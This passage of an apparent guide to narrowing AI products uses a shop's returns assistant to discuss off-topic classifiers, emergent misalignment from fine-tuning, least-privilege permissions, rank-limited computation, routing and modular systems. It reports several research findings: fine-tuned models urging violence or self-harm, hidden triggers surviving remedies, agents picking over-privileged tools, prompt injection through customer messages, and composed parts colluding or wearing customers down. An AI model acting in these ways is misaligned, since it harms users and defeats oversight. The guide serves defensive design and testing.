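The shop can also have a separate program, a topic classifier, check each message before it reaches the assistant. If the classifier labels a message out of scope, the shop's software sends a standard reply instead of passing the message on. A customer who could talk the assistant into writing Python would then also have to get the request past the classifier.

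Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built classifiers to detect off-topic requests at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. A new product has no customer messages to learn from, so they had GPT-4o generate system prompts with related and unrelated requests. They then trained two small models to compare a request with a system prompt and estimate the chance that the request was off-topic. One model processed the two texts together, and the other processed them separately. Because the classifiers learned to make this comparison, a company can use them for a new assistant by supplying a different system prompt.

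In the results below, precision is the share of blocked requests that were off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic requests that the method blocked.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier that reads them separately | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label the request | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
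| Simple measure of similarity between the texts | 0.97 | 0.42 |

These figures come from a test with about as many off-topic requests as valid ones, which makes every method look better than it would where off-topic requests are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are off-topic. At its test rates, the best classifier would block 495 of those and about 1% of the 9,500 valid messages, or 95. Roughly one blocked message in six would then be a mistake. GPT-4o with instructions, at its test rates, would refuse nearly 600 valid messages, more than the number of off-topic ones it would catch.

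The test requests were also synthetic. On a separate public set of jailbreak attempts and harmless requests, paired with random system prompts, the classifier that had looked best caught only 68% of the attempts, while the other caught 82%. Chua and colleagues warn that real messages may differ from synthetic ones and suggest retraining the classifiers on real messages once they arrive. The classifiers need little enough compute for this to be practical, since each took about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest chip.

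*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit structures of proteins and other large molecules to the Protein Data Bank archive. A short call to a language model first labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. This check lets through greetings and questions about submissions or related laboratory methods, and turns away sales pitches and job applications. If a message passes but the archive's documents don't contain an answer, the assistant is instructed to say so.

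A classifier that receives only a returns customer's latest message might block short ones such as "hello" or "yes, the blue one". The shop could also include the assistant's previous question, although this would give an attacker a little more text to exploit. The shop also has to decide how to handle messages that are partly in scope. Blocking the heating-pad message would lose a valid return, so the classifier should pass doubtful messages to the assistant and leave it to decline the medical part.

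### Fine-tuning can change behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also alter how it behaves on subjects that the training never mentioned. Betley and colleagues found a severe form of this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its replies told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

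*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained models on the same kind of flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The harmful replies to unrelated questions largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing them, as well as on the flawed code.

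The same effect occurs outside programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o generate 6,000 requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on the correct answers did not. One model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for companies because their staff are likely to miss subtle errors.

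#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to something like a character that the model could already imitate. They compared the model's internal features before and after training and found one that was active in all their misaligned models, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model trained on bad car advice learns to imitate the sort of speaker who would give it, and so gives bad advice on other subjects too.

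Later experiments support this idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the relevant internal directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

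*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises a third proposal, that training finds a broad change of character more easily than a change confined to one subject.

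These explanations may partly overlap. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. This suggests that much depends on the model a company starts with.

#### How much this should worry a shop

A shop that fine-tunes a model on well-handled returns faces less risk than these examples suggest. In several of the experiments, control models trained on good answers stayed close to normal. Ordinary human writing also seems less dangerous than text from another model. Vetter and colleagues found that web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause misalignment, but artificial questions and answers based on them did. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the resulting model was slightly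 incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Harmful training examples can look normal. The shop's records might include replies from staff who misled customers about their legal rights to avoid paying refunds. If the shop uses another model to write thousands of firm refusals, some may contain the same false claims. Training on either could teach the assistant to deceive customers as well as refuse refunds, so someone should read a sample before training and remove deceptive replies.

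Further training may repair a model that has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which some remedies only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

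#### What to test again

Domingues and colleagues also show why a single test score is not enough. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then compared every model with its original version on 3,202 test items. They measured eight kinds of behaviour: abusive language, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and flattery. For each one, they calculated

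Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad replies before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If deceptive replies rise from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to the maximum.

The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen's low average may partly reflect its design, because the fine-tuning method changed less of it than of the other models. Most earlier studies used a set of eight general questions, which missed some of the changes. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on those questions, but their discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

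After fine-tuning, the shop should test separately for each behaviour that could harm its customers, and run the same tests on the original model. Tests for deception and discrimination are especially important because the assistant decides who gets a refund. The test prompts should cover subjects well outside returns, because bad answers about returns would only show that the model had learned its training examples.

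It should also repeat its tests of general competence and coherence. Domingues and colleagues treat a result as doubtful if misalignment rises while competence falls by more than five points, since a confused model can give harmful answers without a change in character. They scored only coherent replies, and the share of coherent replies fell at least slightly in every model. It should also check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, because earlier research found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. Fine-tuning a second model on the same requests, but with replies that staff have checked, would help show whether a change came from the original replies or from the fine-tuning itself.

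These tests are harder to interpret for a narrow assistant. If it has learned to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything except returns, it will refuse most of the test prompts and appear safe regardless of any changes to the underlying model. The shop should repeat the tests after getting past those refusals with the same methods it uses to look for hidden programming ability. It should also check long conversations about returns for lies and unequal treatment, since those are the conversations the assistant will have with customers.

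## Limiting computation and permissions while the system runs

Disguised requests and careless fine-tuning can defeat a trained refusal, but they don't change an access limit, because the shop's software enforces it. Most access limits apply to tools, such as the one that issues refunds, but researchers have also begun to restrict how much of a model's internal computation a request can use.

### Permissions for the returns assistant

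An administrator can often apply least privilege to ordinary software once, by granting only the access the job needs. An agent, an AI system that plans steps and uses tools by itself, needs tighter limits because the access it needs changes from one request to the next. The returns assistant may read thousands of orders in a year, but it needs only one customer's order at a time. Its permissions should cover only the current task and expire when it ends, and any further access should require new approval. Regulators in Singapore and China recommend least privilege for agents, but the recommendation isn't yet an enforceable rule.

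*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels. For the returns assistant, they might look like this:

| Level | What it restricts | Rule for the returns assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Order lookup, return labels and refunds, but no web browser, email or code |
| Invocation | When it can use a tool | No refund until the software has found a matching order |
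| Argument | What it can ask the tool to do | Only the logged-in customer's orders, and refunds of up to €50 |
| Data | What the tool sends back | Items, prices and dates, without card details |
| Delegation | What it can pass to another AI system | A translation model gets the message but no tools |

The argument level needs the most care. The shop's software should calculate the maximum refund itself, as the lower of €50 and the amount the customer has paid minus any earlier refunds. If a customer paid €38 for a jumper and has already received €10 for late delivery, the limit is €28, even if the assistant requests €45. The software should also take the customer's identity from the login, because if the assistant supplies the customer number, someone may be able to get it to supply another customer's.

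A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. Someone who discovers a message that makes the assistant approve anything could claim €50 on each of 20 orders and collect €1,000. The shop therefore also needs limits per customer and per day. A daily limit of €2,000 guarantees that the assistant can't pay out more than that in a day, whatever it approves, while testing the assistant's refusals can't guarantee this.

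Without access to the open internet, the assistant cannot send order records to a stranger or pick up hidden instructions from a web page, though a customer's message could still contain some. Coding agents have similar limits. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has no network access by default and can edit only the files in its workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both network and file restrictions, because a hijacked agent with access to either the network or sensitive files may use it to bypass the other restriction.

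Permissions can also block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 returns a month and 15% of them are worth more than €50. Staff would have to approve 1,500 refunds a month, which would take 50 hours at two minutes each.

Some newer systems try to avoid such fixed rules by inferring the necessary permissions from each request. However, a request can be ambiguous, and an attacker can word one so that it seems to need more access than it should get. A returns desk handles so few kinds of task that the shop can write the rules by hand.

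### What agents do with access they don't need

Instead of withholding powerful tools from an assistant, a developer could tell it to use them sparingly. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company's database. The powerful tools always worked, while each ordinary tool failed on the first call with a temporary error and worked on the second.

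The researchers tried adding an instruction to follow least privilege, labels rating each tool's privilege from 1 to 10, or both. The labels made models up to 19.3 percentage points less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Irrelevant labels in the same format, which gave response times, had no such effect. For most models, though, the privilege labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools.

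The instruction and labels worked better together. In the best case, the share of tasks a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, the model used more power than it needed or didn't finish in almost half the scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

Training can teach a model more restraint. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to complete computer tasks without exceeding the authority each task required. In the training run they selected, the share of held-out tasks it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and errors in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. At that lower rate, the returns assistant would still make about 79 such errors in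 10,000 returns. Tu and Tu say that training does not replace permission checks or isolation.

Neither experiment removed the powerful tools, so neither measured how many tasks enforcement would prevent. In the scenarios Parkinson and colleagues used, the ordinary tools were enough for every task, so a model that retried with them after an error would complete just as many tasks. A model that gave up would complete fewer, and the shop should test for this before launching the assistant.

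In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a general model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reported that the company's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. This trade-off favours external limits, which can block a particular action without making the model less persistent at everything else. But a persistent model may try more ways round an obstacle, so the limits have to cover every tool it can use.

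### Restricting computation inside the model

Tool permissions can't stop the assistant from writing a diagnosis in the chat window. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose applying least privilege to the model's own computation. Companies normally run the whole model for every request, whether the customer wants to return a jumper or learn chemistry. The proposed system would give each request a privilege level, g, that determines how much of the model's internal computation is available.

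The design has three parts. A monitor collects information about the request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator uses that information to choose g, and an enforcer changes the computation to match. For the shop, the monitor might report that a message comes from a customer rather than the pharmacist, and the allocator might then choose a lower g.

The enforcer works on the grids of weights, called matrices, that a model uses to turn one list of numbers into another. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

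W(g) = Σ bᵢaᵢ, for i from 1 to g

Here bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ is the matching row of A. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Each product bᵢaᵢ has rank one, because its output is a multiple of bᵢ whatever the input. Adding terms allows more varied outputs, and W(g) has rank at most g.

Take a matrix with two rows, (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

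| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First term | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Second term | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum, W(2) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

At full privilege, with g = 2, the input (1, 0) produces (3, 1) and the input (0, 1) produces (1, 3). At g = 1, only the first term remains, and both inputs produce (2, 2). The restricted matrix's output depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, and its two output numbers are always equal, whatever the input. Rewording a prompt therefore can't undo the restriction on this matrix, although information may still reach the answer through other parts of the model.

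#### Training for several levels

Simply dropping terms from a finished model works badly, because its weights were trained to work together at full rank. Rauba and colleagues found that its predictions deteriorated severely well before it reached low ranks. They therefore trained the factors further, using two ranks at every step: the maximum, r, and a lower one chosen at random. If L(g) is the model's prediction loss at rank g, training minimises

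e^(−s_r)L(r) + s_r + e^(−s_g)L(g) + s_g

For each rank, the model learns a value s that sets how much that rank's loss counts. For a fixed loss L, the expression e^(−s)L + s is smallest when s = ln L, which gives the loss a weight of 1/L. A rank with a loss of 4 therefore gets a quarter of the weight of a rank with a loss of 1, so the weakest versions of the model don't dominate training. The added s term stops training from reducing the expression by ignoring a rank.

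After this training, two small language models predicted text almost as well at most of the tested ranks as at full rank, and got gradually worse at the lowest ranks. The training used about a billion tokens of general text. It requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model can't do it.

#### Choosing a level for each request

The allocator's aim is to keep average privilege as low as possible while the system still does its job well enough:

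minimise the average of g(x), subject to average score ≥ u₀

Here g(x) is the privilege given to request x, and u₀ is the lowest average score the company will accept. Rauba and colleagues compared five ways of choosing g on three simple puzzles. In one puzzle, the task was to decide whether a string of letters contained a shorter string, such as "aba". The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

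| How the system chose the rank | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always the lowest | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on practice questions | 92% | 597 |
| Start low and rise step by step while uncertain | 89% | 291 |
| Start low and jump to the highest if uncertain | 90% | 859 |

Raising the rank step by step used less than half the average rank of the fixed setting, although part of that reduction came with a slightly lower score. It also took longer, because the model had to process difficult questions more than once.

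The average rank can be low even when many requests have access to the whole model. If 80% of requests ran at rank 128 and the rest at 2,048, the average would be 512, a quarter of the maximum, but one request in five would still have the whole model available. The allocators in this experiment also raised the rank when the model was uncertain, whether or not the question was permitted. In a shop, a customer who asked for a difficult Python program might get more computation than one who asked to return a jumper. The shop would first need to set a maximum rank for each kind of user, and let uncertainty raise the rank only up to that maximum.

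#### Suppressing one subject

Rauba and colleagues also reduced the rank in individual layers of a model, because reducing it everywhere doesn't target a particular subject. They measured how each reduction affected the model's scores on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most reductions made little difference, but a few lowered scores in some subjects much more than in others.

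The researchers then searched for combinations of reductions that would suppress chosen subjects, scoring each combination by

K − 2S − P

K is the average accuracy on the subjects to keep, and S is the average on those to suppress. P is a penalty that applies when accuracy on any kept subject falls by more than one percentage point. It equals 100 times the excess, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. If physics fell by three points, the penalty would be 2, as much as the search could gain by reducing chemistry accuracy from 100% to zero.

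In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the search found many combinations that lowered performance in chemistry alone or in chemistry and biology together. Rauba and colleagues report no degradation on their other measures in one part of the paper and "limited collateral degradation" in another. Either would be a good result, but the evidence comes from exam questions and a very small model, which probably had little chemistry knowledge to lose. It doesn't show that a returns assistant could lose medical knowledge and keep its ability to recognise a burn. A search through many combinations can also find some that look good by chance, so a company should test its chosen combination on questions the search never used.

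### Whether rank measures capability

Lowering a model's rank does not reliably lower its ability. With a sixteenth of its full rank, Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96% to 98% on all three puzzles, while Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 71% on one of them. A company therefore can't assume that a rank that limits one model will limit another to the same degree. Rauba and colleagues describe rank as a proxy for the computation a model can reach and don't claim that a particular rank matches a particular skill.

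A bigger problem for narrowing a product is that lower ranks affected difficult questions first, and many out-of-scope requests are easy. A model may still be able to suggest rest for a sore shoulder at a rank where it can no longer work out a refund for three items from a discounted bundle. A single rank limit would then harm the shop's own task before it prevented the medical advice. Suppressing particular subjects fits the shop's aim better, but the evidence for it is weaker.

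Rauba and colleagues tested whether lower rank removes an ability or only hides it. They gave Pythia-1B bracket-matching problems but told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At ranks of 512 and above, a simple probe could still read the correct answer from the model's final layer. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance, as did the model when asked normally.

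This is good evidence that very low ranks remove something, at least from that layer. But the clear loss of ability occurred at ranks below 128, the lowest rank in the comparison of allocators, and at 128 the same model still solved 87% of the bracket puzzles. The probe could also have missed information stored in a more complicated form, and the researchers did not repeat the test for chemistry.

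The paper is inconsistent about how secure the method is. According to an appendix, repeated prompts can't recover a suppressed ability unless the system grants more privilege, but the impact statement lists adaptive prompts and fine-tuning as possible ways to recover it. It is safer to assume that recovery is possible, because the appendix's claim depends on the limit having removed every route to the ability.

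The operator also keeps the full weights and can restore the original model by setting g to its maximum, which is useful if the shop's pharmacist needs medical answers that customers shouldn't get. But anyone who takes control of the server can also restore it, without any retraining. The method restricts customers' access without removing the model's abilities, so it would offer no protection if someone published or stole the weights. Customers may not know about such limits, and Rauba and colleagues warn that companies could use them for hidden censorship or discriminatory levels of service.

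### Sending easy requests to weaker models

A company can also match computation to the job by using several models. A program called a router sends easy requests to a cheaper model and difficult ones to a stronger model. Routing doesn't change the models' weights, so a company that rents its models can do it.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on a common set of tasks. Its cost test used 13 leading models from 2025, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate on average. The most economical router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, and the most accurate router improved average accuracy by up to 4%. Several others couldn't match GPT-5 however much they spent. OpenRouter, a commercial router, scored 24.7% lower, although it chose from a different set of models.

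Earlier papers reported better results. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) cites a 2024 router, Hybrid-LLM, reported to make up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality. In the newer comparison, Hybrid-LLM was among the routers that had difficulty saving money without losing accuracy. *LLMRank* (2025) reports quality 1.8% below that of GPT-4-1106 at nearly a twelfth of the cost, but GPT-4-1106 is an old and expensive model. A company should measure the saving against the model it would otherwise use today.

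Even a large saving may not be worth the extra mistakes. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 messages a month, and a strong model costs 2 cents per message while a weak one costs 0.2 cents. Sending 7,000 easy messages to the weak model would cut the bill from €200 to €74. If the weak model made mistakes on 3% of those messages and the strong one on 1%, the shop would get 140 more mistakes. It would save 90 cents per extra mistake, which is probably less than it costs to correct a wrong refund.

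The shop may not need a sophisticated router. Li and colleagues found that leading routing methods performed similarly, and suggest that much of their benefit may come from recognising broad types of request, such as mathematics or code. The shop already knows from its returns form whether a customer wants a label, a refund or help with a faulty product. It could send label requests to the weak model and reports of faults to the strong one, then check both groups for mistakes.

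Routing saves money more reliably than it narrows the system. A weak general model may still write simple Python, and a customer could reach the strong model by making a request look difficult. The shop should therefore check whether a message is in scope before it judges the message's difficulty. The limits on refunds and order records should also stay the same whichever model replies, so that a customer can't get a larger refund by reaching the strong model.

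## Combining narrow systems to do broader work

A router picks one model for each message, but handling a single return may take several skills in turn. The shop could build its assistant from five parts, one each to find the order, work out what is wrong with the product, apply the returns policy, calculate the refund and write the reply. Each part has a narrower job, so the shop can test it more easily and give it fewer permissions. But if the shop kept adding parts for warranty claims, late deliveries and shopping advice, it could end up with something close to the general model it was trying to avoid.

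### Broad systems made of limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) discussed distilling single specialists, then asked how a large collection of them could do everything people want from a general system. He described services that each deliver a limited result using limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, takes in one text, produces another and stops. Some researchers worry that a very capable AI agent would gather resources or resist shutdown because this would help it reach almost any goal. Drexler replied that such behaviour would make a service like translation worse by taking effort away from the task.

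These limits restrict a service's task but not its knowledge. Drexler pointed out that a good translator may need to know about sport, chemistry and history. By this definition, a part can contain a general model and still provide a limited service, so dividing the work doesn't limit capability.

Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover regions of it. To fill gaps, he proposed a service that develops new services. It works out what people want, then builds, tests and updates a system to provide it. He considered the complete collection a form of general intelligence. He argued that people could control the collection better than a single general agent, because the systems in use would stay fixed while separate ones did the development. Developers could also test each component, reuse the reliable ones and have competing systems criticise each other's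 work.

The shop can copy this separation. When the assistant receives a warranty claim that none of its parts can handle, it should pass the claim to staff, who can decide whether to commission a new part. If the assistant could create parts for itself, its written scope would no longer limit what it did.

Keep The Future Human proposes composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. No component would come close to AGI, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. Under this proposal, the components would communicate in a form people can follow, even though another form might be more efficient. In the shop, the components could exchange short records such as "heating pad, bought 12 May, customer reports a burn", so that staff could see which component had caused a wrong decision.

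### Small models for individual steps

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that small models can do most of the language work in agents. It counts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small. An agent typically needs only a few of a large model's abilities because it repeats the same kinds of task. Much of its output also goes to software that accepts only one format, and developers can cheaply fine-tune a small model to use that format every time.

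The paper cites Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights that matched models of 30 billion on common-sense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times as fast. Another small model, xLAM-2-8B, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Newer models have since replaced the large ones in these comparisons. The scores are for single models, so they don't show how well an agent built from small models would work. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since some of the models and software the paper recommends are its own.

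The paper suggests that developers replace a large model by recording an agent's calls to it, removing private data and grouping the calls into recurring tasks. They then fine-tune a small model for each task, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and retrain it as usage changes. They keep a large model for open conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends using small models by default and large ones only for hard cases, such as safety-critical judgements.

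The paper's case rests mainly on cost and convenience, not on narrowness, and Phi-2 is itself a general model.

The most common objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The paper responds that developers can fine-tune the small model, choose a design that suits its size, or let it reason for longer. Lang1's results on hospital records support fine-tuning, although several specialist models in finance and medicine performed worse than newer general models. The paper also argues that agents break problems into steps so simple that deeper understanding adds little. That may be true of each step, but adding steps creates more chances for mistakes.

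### How mistakes add up

Suppose each of the shop's five parts succeeds 98% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.98^5, or about 90%. For ten parts it is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If the shop split its five parts into ten simpler ones, each would need an error rate of 1% instead of 2% to keep the overall success rate at about 90%.

If five parts each fail on 2% of returns, the assistant will get between 90% and 98% of returns right. The result is 90% if no two parts fail on the same return, and 98% if all five fail on the same difficult ones. Real mistakes are rarely independent, but that can't move the result outside this range. The 98% accuracy of each part is more doubtful, because the shop probably measured it by giving each part correct inputs. In the finished assistant, each part after the first has to work from whatever the previous one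 produced.

Checks between steps can stop mistakes before they reach the customer. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of that step's errors and sends those returns to staff. For 1,000 returns, again assuming independence, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Right without staff | Wrong | Sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 904 | 96 | 0 |
| Checks that catch 90% of errors | 904 | 9 | 87 |
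| The same checks, but they also stop 2% of correct results | 817 | 9 | 174 |

The checks prevent about 90% of wrong decisions. But each return passes through five checks, so even a small rate of false alarms doubles the work for staff.

The shop could instead have a part try again when a check finds an error. If second attempts also succeeded 98% of the time, about 98.8% of returns would be handled correctly after five steps and 97.7% after ten. However, a model that misreads a message once will often misread it again, and a check that uses the same model may miss the mistake for the same reason. Comparing the result with something outside the model, such as the order records, is safer. If ordinary code found the order and calculated the refund without error, the success rate would rise from 90% to 94% before the shop added any checks.

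### When one general model does better

A general model that handles the whole return is more accurate than the unchecked parts if it gets more than about 90% of returns right. If it gets 94% right, it would make 60 mistakes in 1,000 returns, while the parts with accurate checks would make 9 and send 87 returns to staff. The general model is then the better choice for the shop if 51 more mistakes would cost less than 87 staff reviews.

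A general model also keeps the customer's whole message available at every stage. If a customer writes that a heating pad "stopped working after it burnt my arm", a part that sorts complaints might pass on only "stopped working". The later parts would then approve the refund and never report the burn. Dividing the work is risky when the steps depend closely on each other, or when requests vary so much that nobody can plan the steps in advance. Even a task that sounds narrow may need broad knowledge. *Keep The Future Human* gives the example of self-driving cars, which need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough to be safe.

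Joining the parts also costs money. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that specialised systems can be harder to coordinate, less efficient to create and store, and slower to adapt when the work changes. Most people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. The NVIDIA researchers accept that specialised models may leave hardware underused and that a company running its own models needs skilled staff. They point to falling set-up costs and better scheduling software, but concede the economics depend on the case.

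For a small shop, the savings probably won't cover the extra work. Suppose it handles 10,000 returns a month and each return takes five model calls. At 1 cent per call, a large model would cost €500 a month. Small models at a twentieth of the price would save €475, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. A company with a thousand times as many returns would save €475,000 a month and could afford a team of engineers.

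Drexler's best answer to the cost objection is that a supplier could test a component once and sell it to hundreds of shops. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that modular systems may take more engineering than a single large network, but suggests that limits on computing power could make them the more practical choice. Those limits would have to come from governments, so they don't help a shop choosing a system now.

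### When the parts act as one system

A set of narrow systems may also behave like the general agent it was meant to replace. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Together the four systems plan for higher earnings, though none of them pursues that goal by itself. The designers in this example intended the result, but Carlsmith thinks complex interactions could produce similar behaviour by accident.

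The same thing could happen on a much smaller scale in the shop. Suppose one part drafts several refusals, a second predicts how likely the customer is to give up after reading each one, and ordinary code sends the draft with the lowest expected cost. The assembled system will select the wording most likely to make customers give up on refunds the shop owes them, even though no part was built to cheat them.

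Drexler shared this concern. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he called for research into how connected services might develop agent-like behaviour. He argued that developers can learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, which should be easier than confining a single agent that can modify itself. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on developers noticing the trouble in time.

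The shop can reduce the risk through its choice of coordinator for the five parts. The NVIDIA paper describes one design in which a language model decides which tool or model to call next, and another in which ordinary code controls the sequence. If code always runs the shop's parts in the same order, they can do little except process returns, but a language model could combine them in ways nobody planned. Fixed code suits a returns desk because the shop knows the steps in advance. It would not suit Carlsmith's automated executive, whose work changes with each plan.

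People can also perform some of the steps as a check. Carlsmith thinks this could be valuable but expects companies to remove human steps as AI systems get faster. He adds that a human step may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain the rest of the system. For example, an employee might approve hundreds of refunds an hour without reading them.

Collusion is a more serious version of the problem, in which the parts that should check each other cooperate to deceive people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting what an AI system knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. But the paper also discusses collusion between superintelligent systems as a dangerous behaviour. It proposes a separate guardrail, an AI system with no goals of its own, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action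 will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

Drexler argued that developers can make collusion very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions in full view of each other. Developers should therefore use many different systems, assign some to find fault with others, and have them start each case with no memory of the last. Each system should receive only the information its task needs. A single critic that doesn't cooperate can then expose the others' deception. Drexler did not test this reasoning, and a cheaply built product may not meet his conditions. Five parts made by giving different prompts to one general model are few and very similar, so the shop should use a different model or ordinary software for the most important checks.

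### Testing the assembled product

The shop should run complete returns through the assistant, from the customer's first message to the refund and reply, and compare the results with each part's test score. If five parts that each scored 98% handle only 80% of returns correctly, the error rates measured in testing can explain at most half of the failures. The rest must come from parts doing worse on each other's outputs than on the test inputs, or from information lost between steps. To find lost information, testers can put an important detail in the customer's message, such as a burn, and see whether it reaches the part that needs it.

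They should also test the checks by inserting mistakes, such as another customer's order number or a refund that is €10 too high. The share the checks catch replaces the assumed 90% in the calculation. The mistakes should resemble those the parts make, because absurd ones are too easy to catch.

Developers need to test out-of-scope requests on the whole assistant because one part may reword a request before passing it to another. The part that writes replies might refuse a customer who asks for a diagnosis, but answer if an earlier part rewords the request as "explain the likely cause of the shoulder pain". A customer could also hide instructions in a message, and a later part might follow them because they seem to come from inside the system. A part that reads order records and a part that sends messages may each be harmless alone, but together they could send one customer's details to another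 customer.

Some failures appear only in the timing or the overall pattern of results. If the refund tool pays a customer but responds too slowly, the software may try again and pay twice. Two parts may keep sending the same case to each other. To catch a system that talks customers out of valid claims, the shop has to check outcomes across many conversations, including how many customers with valid claims gave up.

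The shop should repeat these tests whenever it changes a part, even if the new version scores better on its own. A new order-finding part might make fewer mistakes but write dates with the month first. If the policy part reads the day first, it will treat a purchase on 5 June as one on 6 May and may refuse a return that is still within the 30-day limit.

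## Choosing a point on the trade-off

A shop that tests several versions of its returns assistant will rarely find one that is both the most competent and the narrowest. One version may accept nearly every valid return but also write Python, while another refuses Python requests but also turns away some customers who want to return shoes. Before deciding how much competence to give up for narrowness, the shop needs to know which versions are worth considering.

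### Tracing the curve

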